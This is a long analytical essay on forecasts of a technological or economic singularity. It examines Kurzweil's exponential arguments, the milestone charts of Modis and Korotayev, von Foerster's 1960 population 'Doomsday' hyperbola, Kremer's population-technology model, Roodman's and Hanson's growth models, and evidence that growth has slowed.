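Kurzweil often describes the present as the "knee" of the curve, where growth that had been too slow to notice suddenly turns steep. But an exponential has no such point, as Kelly objected, because where it looks steep depends on the scale of the axes. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis agreed, but in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he suggested defining the knee as the moment when growth begins to seriously affect society. He placed the knee of US oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport and cumulative output was about 7% of its eventual ceiling. From this and two other cases he concluded that a process at its knee has at most a 14-fold increase ahead of it, too little to be alarming.

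This rule does not work for computing. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1990, when a leading Intel processor had about a million transistors. Modis's own chart of Intel processors goes up to several billion transistors. Neither the effect on society nor the shape of the curve shows how much growth remains.

A more serious difficulty is that computing power is not intelligence. Kurzweil accepted this, writing that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling way to develop the software was to copy the brain's design. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries, and he expected the technology to be viable by 2030. He also mentioned training large neural networks, combined with other methods, to acquire knowledge from written documents.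 Today's leading AI systems came mostly from this second route. That counts in his favour because his forecast did not depend on brain scanning, though he had not predicted which method would work first.

The need for software makes the date much harder to predict than the logarithm implied, because we can't work out how long it will take to find a missing idea from the doubling time of computing power. Cheaper computing can shorten the search by letting researchers try more ideas, but how much it helps is an empirical question that can't be answered from the price of computation.

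Greater machine intelligence also does not necessarily bring rapid social change. While computation per dollar rose a billionfold, the economies of rich countries kept growing at a few percent a year. A defender can reply that a threshold argument predicts this, since machines that fall short of human ability still need people to work alongside them, and the large effects come only when they don't. Kurzweil expected machines that reached human level to soar past it, because a computer can pass on what it has learned at once, while a person who learns French cannot copy the skill into someone else's head. His team spent years training one research computer to recognize speech, and anyone else could then download the result in seconds. The threshold argument makes steady economic growth compatible with his forecast, but it also means that this growth cannot count as evidence for the forecast.

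### Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil based his case on progress in general as well as on computers. He claimed that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Progress in general has no unit of measurement, so he used lists of major events. His charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, events from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between them shrink towards the present.

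One of these charts uses a list from Modis (2002), *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. Modis pooled 302 dates from 13 sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and reduced them to 28 milestones. He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Nobody can measure this directly, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then proportional to one over the gap that follows it. So in any list whose gaps get shorter, each milestone adds more complexity than the last, whatever the events are.

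The way people choose events can make the gaps between them shrink. Modis sorted his dates into intervals that widened logarithmically further back in time, and chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates. Suppose a historian names five events, from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. The rate of change seems to rise tenfold from each gap to the next and would reach infinity today. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have put the singularity in 1500.

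People know more about recent events and find them more important, so a list made without any such rule can have the same bias. The evidence is also thinnest for the last century. Of the 12 lists that Modis took from others, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought Sagan's calendar format had distorted its dates. Modis supplied most of the recent milestones himself. Farming, writing and steam engines did arrive at shrinking intervals, but the charts cannot show how much of the acceleration comes from history and how much from the choice of events.

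Modis fitted two curves to his milestones. In the first, the complexity added grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. In calendar time, this curve has a finite-time singularity. The next gaps between milestones would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, which add up to about 25 years and put the singularity around 2020. The second curve, the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic, put the fastest change around 1990. Modis preferred the logistic, partly on common sense and partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. But 30% is not low enough to reject the exponential. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes Modis's milestones as consistent with either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

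Two decades later, Modis checked the forecasts in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve had predicted one around 2033. The exponential forecast did badly, since change did not become infinitely fast around 2020. But Modis himself judged what counted as a milestone, and someone else might have chosen the smartphone for 2008.

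Modis has since accepted AI as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave it an importance comparable to the internet's, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had forecast. The 2026 paper uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. It puts complexity near its historical peak and the next milestone around 2050. But Modis fitted the curve to the first 13 milestones, and it peaks between the 13th and the 14th. Every fitted point is therefore on the rising side, and the decline comes from his choice of a bell-shaped curve. Modis calls the method a heuristic and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

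Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the milestones that Kurzweil had borrowed from Modis. Kurzweil had described the pattern as exponential, but Korotayev found that the number of milestones per year closely followed 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029. He applied the same method to a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled separately and got almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Each hyperbola accounted for about 99.9% of the variation.

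Korotayev had seriously doubted both lists and objected to the selection and dating of many of their events. Their agreement changed his mind, because Modis and Panov had worked independently and had no source in common. That rules out copying, but two people working independently can both tend to name more events closer to their own time. This tendency would also account for the formula. If each milestone on a list is half as far from the singularity as the one before, the rate is exactly 2 divided by the time remaining, very close to Korotayev's result. A near-perfect fit is also less impressive when the dates run from billions of years ago to the last few decades, because any list with a few events at each scale will come close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

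Even so, Korotayev did not predict a singularity. World population had followed a similar hyperbola but left it in the early 1970s, decades before the date when that equation went to infinity. He thought the pace of technological and social development had begun to slow in the same way, and he read the dates 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point. Panov's own calculation had put the singularity in 2004. Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev made three different forecasts from largely the same events. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) also describes a cosmic phase, lasting a few billion years, in which development slowed. This counts against treating acceleration as a general law of complexity.

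### How the dated forecasts have fared

Kurzweil puts dates on his forecasts, so others can check them, but the results depend on who scores them and how strictly. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own forecasts for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct. The table uses a stricter rule, under which the event had to happen by the date he gave. The forecasts come from the 2001 essay, except those in the first and last rows.

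| Forecast | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 2009 computers will "disappear", with displays written directly onto the retina | Ordinary use in 2009 | Wrong |
| Supercomputers will match the brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010 | Speed of the fastest machine | Two to three years late |
| By about 2020 computers will read documents on their own, understanding and modelling the contents | Judgement about what counts as understanding | Disputable |
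| Around 2023, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | Speed and price of consumer graphics cards | Missed |
| Human-level AI by 2029 | Tasks that people can do | Still open |

In the first row's forecast, Kurzweil expected devices in people's glasses and contact lenses to provide full-immersion virtual reality, and very fast wireless connections to be available everywhere. A lenient judge might give him credit for the spread of mobile internet access, but people in 2009 were still using ordinary screens.

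His hardware forecasts are a better test of the threshold argument because they can be checked without interpretation. At the end of 2010, the fastest supercomputer ran at about 2.6 × 10^15 calculations per second, roughly an eighth of his target. Supercomputers were improving so quickly that one had passed the target by mid-2013. The eightfold shortfall delayed the milestone by less than three years, which fits the claim that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the shortfall.

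The price of computation lagged further behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2023 the fastest consumer graphics card cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second, or about 6.6 × 10^14 in the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks. Even by the higher figure, $1,000 bought only about a fiftieth of the computation he had forecast. Closing that gap would take nearly six doublings, or about 14 years if each takes 2.5 years.

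For his larger thresholds, the delay could push the date into the next century. If we start from the 2023 price and count the lower-precision arithmetic, $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to all human brains around 2080 with a doubling time of 1.5 years, or around 2120 with a doubling time of 2.5 years.

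## The case from hyperbolic growth in world history

Researchers who study world population and output have used curves that, unlike Kurzweil's, reach infinity at a finite date, so fitting the curve to the data gives the date directly. The best-known example is *Doomsday*, a short 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Mora and Amiot. It put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026.

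Von Foerster and his two colleagues began with the logistic curve, which ecologists used for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. As such a population becomes denser, its members compete for food and its growth rate falls. The three argued that this need not hold for a species whose members can communicate. People can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people make a stronger coalition, which copes better with hazards and raises the standard of living. So they guessed that the percentage growth rate of the human population rises as some power of its size.

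To test the guess, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out any that seemed merely to copy another, and chose the curve that made the squared errors as small as possible. With N as the number of people and t as the calendar year, the result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is a hyperbola with a growth exponent r of 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01. Each doubling takes about half of the time left until the singularity. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its equation gives 0.50.) The typical error was about 7%, and the margin on the date was ±5.5 years.

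The three researchers also argued that the predicted date had been stable for centuries. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the equation and the population evidence of the day. Each error is between about a seventh and a quarter of the time then left before that date. They put their own error at about ten years.

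### How the formula fared after 1960

The table puts the year into the formula and compares the result with present United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
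| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For about three decades, the hyperbolic formula predicted too few people. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a retrospective for Science by the economist Javier Birchenall, who wrote that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s and that the formula consistently outperformed them.

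World population fell below the formula's prediction about halfway to the doomsday date of November 13, 2026. An article by the historian Alan MacEachern, adapted in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts the start of the shortfall around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the prediction in 1994. The disagreement is small, because the formula and the actual count were within about 2% of each other in both years.

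The growth rate fell below the hyperbolic curve much earlier than the population did. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the all-time peak in population growth to the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, and remarks that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". On the hyperbola, growth should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. The actual rate was above the curve in the 1960s, at about 2%, but fell below it in the mid-1970s and was about 1.5% by 1994, half of what the formula required. Faster growth in the 1960s had put the population above the curve, and it took some twenty years of slower growth to bring it back to the predicted level. Anyone who checked only the population would have thought the forecast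 sound long after its central assumption, a rising growth rate, had failed.

The date has now passed, with the world population at about 8.3 billion. Researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, 2026). The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error. Moving the singularity to the late end of the margin, in mid-2032, without changing the rest of the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the model as exponential, but an exponential model could not have produced a doomsday date.

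Birchenall also offers a counterexample to the claim about Charlemagne. An observer in 200 BC who extrapolated from the preceding Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. A standard set of estimates puts the world's population at 50 million in 1000 BC and 150 million in 200 BC. A hyperbola with r = 2 through those two points reaches infinity even earlier, around AD 200. Population growth slowed soon afterwards and took more than a thousand years to pick up again. So the predicted date looks stable only to observers in certain periods, and they could not have known which periods those were.

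### How far it was a joke

Parts of the paper are plainly comic. Its most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The formula, run backwards, puts the first human being, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, with the comment that not even astronomers had proposed so old a universe. The paper also mentions a proposal to send surplus people into space, with the regret that nobody can give them a permit to return. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, which was part of his reason for choosing the date, according to Hindustan Times. The fitted date of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its margin of five and a half years is too wide to single out a particular day.

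TIME (1960) reported that month that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity, and that he used the equation to show that a population with an accelerating growth rate was headed for trouble. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half. The measures they listed included heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

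MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found no statement that settles whether the equation was a joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, he notes that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, never broke character in public and never wrote about population again. When *Science* sent him a joke letter that it planned to print, von Foerster himself took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned of his mistake. Other readers missed the humour too. Critics wrote to *Science* that the work was "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", while textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation for decades, usually at face value.

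The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut that Von Foerster and colleagues asked for. A defender can therefore call the paper a successful warning, but only by giving up its prediction. If people can change the growth rate by deciding to have fewer children, then the long record of acceleration did not guarantee that it would continue, and the same may be true of other hyperbolic trends.

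### Why more people might mean faster growth

The idea of a coalition against nature does not explain why the exponent should be close to 2. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The second is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. If one farmer works out how to rotate crops, a million others can copy the method.

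Kremer's simplest model works in four steps:

1. Output depends on technology, people and land. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Extra people add to output, but each adds less than the one before because they share the same fields.
2. Population adjusts to the food supply. Output per person is A·p^(α−1). When it is above subsistence, more children survive, the population grows and output per person falls back. So p settles at the level the technology can support, which is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
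3. People have ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas a year, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to p.
4. The loop closes. Since the population follows technology, its percentage growth rate is also proportional to p.

The last step gives dp/dt = kp², the growth equation with r = 2. If α is one half, for example, doubling the level of technology quadruples the population the land can support, and four times as many people improve technology at four times the percentage rate.

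The third step is the most open to doubt because it assumes that an inventor improves technology by a fixed percentage no matter how advanced it already is. Perhaps each invention adds only a fixed amount, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. The same steps then give r = 1 + α, which is still above 1 (about 1.67 if α is two thirds). The singularity would disappear only if ideas became harder to find much faster than this. The exact exponent depends on details that nobody knows well. But a strength of Kremer's account is that an exponent above 1 follows from a wide range of assumptions, provided that more technology always leads to more people.

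A common objection is that some societies, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and industrial Britain, contributed far more inventions than their share of the world's population would suggest. The objection is fair for a model that has to explain where ideas appear. It matters less for a model of the whole world, because ideas spread and a larger world contains more places that might become the next Greece or Britain. But it means that the rate of invention also varied for reasons other than population, which a smooth curve leaves out.

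Kremer tested the model against population estimates that begin a million years ago, when there may have been 125,000 people. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. On average, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population accounted for about 92% of the variation in growth rates. His slope of 0.524 points per billion implies a hyperbola with a numerator of about 191 billion, compared with 179 billion for Von Foerster and colleagues. Starting from the 1960 population, Kremer's hyperbola would reach its singularity around 2023. The two results are close but not independent, since both depend heavily on the same rapid growth in recent centuries.

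Kremer did not forecast a singularity. His theory, the best explanation of hyperbolic growth, also gives a reason for that growth to end. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to technology and also depends on income. Poor families have more surviving children as they become richer, but above some income, further gains lead families to choose to have fewer. As growth speeds up, technology begins to improve faster than population grows, incomes rise above subsistence, and population growth eventually falls. This matches what demographers call the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow.

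### A test on regions that the sea divided

A correlation between population and its growth rate over time could have other causes, since many things have increased together over the last few centuries. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. During the last ice age, seas were low and people could carry tools and skills across land bridges between continents. When the ice melted, around 10,000 BC, the sea covered these bridges and separated the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. They remained out of effective contact until European voyages around and after 1500.

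If the regions started with similar technology, they had similar population densities, so the larger ones had more people. Under Kremer's mechanism, the larger regions should then have produced more ideas, improved their technology faster and become more densely populated. The model therefore predicts that the regions should rank in the same order by population density in 1500 as by land area, which could easily have proved false.

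| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.4 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | far smaller | 0 |

The prediction mostly came true. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and spear-thrower used on the Australian mainland. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out thousands of years before Europeans arrived. Tasmania is the doubtful case, because the higher estimate of its population would make it denser than Australia. Kremer's figure for the Americas corresponds to about 14 million people. Many historians now prefer 50 million or more, but this would not change the order of the regions.

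Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by the sea is the best evidence that the feedback loop between population and technology existed. Reverse causation is hard to imagine, because technology didn't determine how much land the sea cut off. But there are only five regions, and a large region has advantages besides its number of people, such as more varied climates and more wild species that farmers might domesticate. Much of Australia is desert, which would have kept its population sparse at any level of technology before 1500. The test supports the claim that larger populations had faster progress while births followed the food supply, but it can't be used to date a singularity, because it would support that claim equally well if r were 1.5 or 2.5.

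### Extending the curve to economic output

After population stopped growing hyperbolically, researchers who still expected a singularity turned to other data. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, used population and economic output over two thousand years, along with share prices, including an American index extended back to about 1790. Sornette had studied financial crashes, and the two applied a bubble model of the kind described earlier, in which oscillations speed up.

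The oscillations are regular on a logarithmic scale of the time left before the singularity. If one cycle lasts from 800 to 400 years before it, the next lasts from 400 to 200, and the next from 200 to 100. Growth can therefore be slow in some centuries and fast in others while the curve still heads for infinity. The researchers found that their series were compatible with a common singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

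They did not expect anything to become infinite. They knew that the population growth rate had been falling since a peak they dated to 1970, about 80 years before the projected singularity. Since 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, they took this early slowdown as normal for a singularity in a finite world. They thought the world had already begun a transition to some new regime.

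The common date is weaker evidence than it looks. Economic output is population multiplied by output per person, and output per person changed so little before about 1800 that ancient output figures mostly reflect population. The two series therefore share most of their history and will tend to give the same singularity date. The oscillations also add adjustable numbers to the equation, so it can fit a slowdown like that of the late twentieth century as the slow part of a cycle. That may be correct, but an equation this flexible gets little support from fitting a slowdown. The predicted date had also moved 26 years later in the 41 years since the 1960 paper.

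### Why Roodman added randomness

The most careful attempt so far is by David Roodman, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he used estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. He thought earlier researchers had treated chance badly.

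An ordinary fit assumes that history follows one smooth curve and that each data point deviates from it independently. But actual shocks persist. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the following decades started from the smaller population that survived. The effects of a lucky run of inventions also persist, and if growth feeds on itself, they speed up later growth too. A fit that ignores this persistence will understate the uncertainty, because it treats every later data point as independent evidence for the curve when many of them reflect the same few accidents.

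Roodman therefore added random shocks at every moment. Without randomness, A^(1−r) falls steadily towards zero, and the singularity occurs when it reaches zero. In his version, a similar quantity drifts downward while the shocks push it up and down. Two worlds with the same laws and starting point can reach zero decades apart. The model therefore gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single t*, and researchers can also estimate the typical size of the shocks from the data.

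Roodman's best fit had a growth exponent of about 1.55, meaning each doubling of world output raised its percentage growth rate by a little under half. The median date for infinite output was 2047, though Roodman did not take the infinity literally. When he added natural resources to a larger model, runs could end in collapse as well as explosion. He concluded that the long-run record is evidence of instability, whereas most economists assume steady growth.

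He also tested how well the model would have predicted the past. For each period, he fitted it only to earlier data, generated a distribution of forecasts for the next observation, and checked where the real value fell. If the model is right, real values should fall about equally often in each tenth of the distribution. But during the industrial revolution, output repeatedly came in near the top, so growth was faster than even a model of accelerating growth predicted. In recent decades, output has come in low. The model also assumes that random shocks in one period are independent of those in the next, yet it missed in the same direction several times in a row, apparently because industrialization was a cluster of related changes.

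The recent misses affect the predicted date. If we ignore the randomness, the earlier formula gives the time left as 1/(g(r−1)), where g is the present growth rate. With an exponent of 1.55, a singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth was about 3%. Starting from 3% with the same exponent, the time left is about 61 years, which puts the singularity around 2080. The median of 2047 therefore depends on the world economy returning to a path that it has been falling behind for half a century. A date around 2080 would still be in this century, but it requires growth to start rising again now.

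### The dates together

The table also includes the dates from lists of historical milestones, since these come from hyperbolas too.

| Work | What the curve describes | Date of infinity | Margin or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | World population, from AD 0 | 2026.87 | 5.5 years either way |
| Johansen and Sornette (2001) | Population, output and share prices | 2052 | 10 years either way |
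| Modis (2002), exponential version | 28 milestones | About 2020 | None |
| Panov's own calculation | Milestones | 2004 | None |
| Korotayev (2018) | Modis's milestones | 2029 | None |
| Korotayev (2018) | Panov's milestones | 2027 | None |
| Roodman (2020) | World output, from 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) | Simulated dates differ by decades |

The predicted dates all fall between 2004 and 2052. For the population and output curves, much of this agreement comes from the formula for the time left, though defenders sometimes present it as agreement among independent methods. World population grew at about 2% a year in the 1960s, and with r = 2 that leaves 50 years. World output grew at about 5% a year in the same decade, and with r = 1.5 that leaves 40. Any hyperbola that matches late twentieth-century growth rates has to reach infinity within a few decades of that period. The cluster of dates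 shows what is already undisputed, that recent growth was very fast by historical standards.

The strongest argument for the hyperbola, which doesn't depend on any of these dates, is that population growth has accelerated. Between a million years ago and the 1960s, the population rose from perhaps 125,000 to more than 3 billion, and its growth rate rose from about 0.0003% a year to about 2%. Constant growth can't describe that record. If population had always grown at 2% a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have descended from a single couple living around the year 900. A forecaster who expects steady growth of a few percent for the rest of this century is also extrapolating, and from a much shorter stretch of history. Ancient population figures are rough guesses, and it's uncertain how much they can establish about the exact curve, but no plausible correction would bring the Stone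 Age growth rate close to today's. Unlike most curves fitted to history, the hyperbola also has a mechanism that researchers can state in four steps and have tested on separate continents.

The case is weak today because this mechanism no longer works in most of the world. Faster growth required each advance in technology to produce more people, who then produced more ideas, but richer families now have fewer children. Researchers estimate the exponent from a past economy in which the mechanism did work. For world output to return to hyperbolic growth, something else that produces ideas would have to multiply as output grows. The usual candidate is AI systems that can do research.

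## The case that growth comes in phases and levels off

On a hyperbola, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution are parts of one smooth acceleration. The same history could also be a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Hanson (2000) fitted a curve of this second kind to world output over the last two million years. His curve allows a much sharper acceleration this century than any in the past, but it never reaches infinity.

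### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who inferred output from population by assuming that income per person was roughly constant for most of history. For years before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates, which start with about 10,000 people two million years ago. The series has 54 data points.

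Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponentials. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and a fast-growing term can stay too small to notice for thousands of years before it overtakes the slower ones. He chose the terms that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10% error counts equally in the Stone Age and in 1950. With four exponentials the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Some of the improvement comes from the exponential model having eight adjustable numbers instead of the hyperbola's three.

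One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognizable era. It seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson's preferred version drops it and combines the old economy, x, with the new one, y, as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. The larger a is, the more abrupt the switch. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it gave a = 0.094. Hanson attributed this low value to farming and industry helping each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

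| What grew | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The first row describes the largest animal brains in the fossil record. Hanson included it as a rough guide to growth before the human economy.

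Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy did not grow this fast earlier is that a new mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the present mode depends on specialists who share knowledge through science.

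### What the modes imply about this century

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each past increase in speed gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 70-million-fold in a year.

The date is less certain. Hanson counted how many times output doubled under each mode before the next one took over. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the growth of brains did, it will end in 2072. A second way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. In the scenario he charted, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

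In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson made the same argument with rounder numbers. He wrote that the economy now doubles every 15 years, that past jumps sped up growth between 60-fold and 250-fold, and that the next doubling time would be "from a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. He thought only a cheap substitute for human labour could cause such a jump, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post on his blog, adds that each past transition took less time than one doubling under the old mode. If that pattern holds, the next transition would take less than 15 years.

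None of these curves has a finite-time singularity, because the sum of finitely many exponentials is finite at any given time. An infinite series of modes could have one. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before. With a 15-year doubling time, the present mode lasts 150 years, the next lasts a year and a half, and the one after that lasts five and a half days. Infinitely many modes would fit into 152 years. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect such a series. He assumed growth would run into physical limits, probably within a few decades of the next jump.

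The forecast depends on only two jumps in the human economy and a loose comparison with brain growth. Hanson tested the method by fitting the models only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the real figure of 37. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the shift to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. But it got the new doubling time almost exactly right, so he trusted the method more for speeds than for dates. By December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

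In Hanson's preferred model, the old and new economies contribute equally in 2020, so total growth should be the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year. The sum of four exponentials has a doubling time of 15 years, which means growth of 4.7%. World output grew by about 3% in 2019, so both curves overestimated growth, as the hyperbolas did.

### Why richer people stopped multiplying

The other rival to the hyperbola is that the acceleration ended around 1960, which would explain that shortfall. Kremer's feedback loop depends on every gain in output producing more people, and the demographic transition broke that link. When a country starts to grow richer, better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths, especially among children. Parents keep having large families for a generation or more, so the population surges. Then families shrink because more children survive, each child costs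 more to educate, and women have more opportunities for paid work. Eventually births fall to about the level of deaths, or below it.

The surge in the middle helps to explain why population growth was fastest just before the hyperbola stopped fitting the data. Growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average of about 0.4% a year, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. The report also put the probability of a global peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

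Population would have fallen below the hyperbola even if parents had kept having as many children as they could feed. On the 1960 curve, growth reaches 4% a year in about 2002 and 10% in about 2017. The fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century managed roughly 4% from births alone, and women cannot bear children fast enough to reach 10%.

Growth in world output has slowed too. Output doubled in about 14 years in the 1960s and now takes 23. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-term trend, but it still takes the longer history as support for the idea that growth could increase radically.

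Tractors and power looms greatly increased what each worker could produce, but they could not invent better machines, so they could not replace the missing people in sustaining hyperbolic growth. In an industrial economy, more output mostly leads to more machines, not more people. Some of the extra wealth pays for universities and laboratories, but it no longer enlarges the population they recruit from.

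### Steady growth at the economic frontier

The countries with the most advanced technology show less acceleration than the world as a whole. A report for Open Philanthropy on the chance of "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, notes that output per person in these countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. World output accelerated for much of that time, partly because population growth was still speeding up and partly because poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

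According to Open Philanthropy, growth sped up because labour, capital and technology all grew when output grew, and together they had increasing returns, meaning that doubling all three more than doubled output. In the late nineteenth century, the demographic transition stopped labour from growing with output. Capital and technology still did, but those two alone did not have increasing returns.

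Productivity growth may be slower than even a constant percentage rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by a roughly fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this is also a theory of phases, but growth within each phase is linear (r = 0 in the earlier equation). For example, if productivity rises each year by 2% of today's level, its growth rate falls from 2% now to 1% after 50 years. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reported that professional forecasts also fit the additive model better than the exponential one. The yearly amount could increase again, but the model gives no reason to expect this at any particular date.

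### When ideas become harder to find

Steady growth at the frontier has needed ever more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Its best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. At today's productivity, a research workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need at least 36 years, rather than two, to double the number of transistors.

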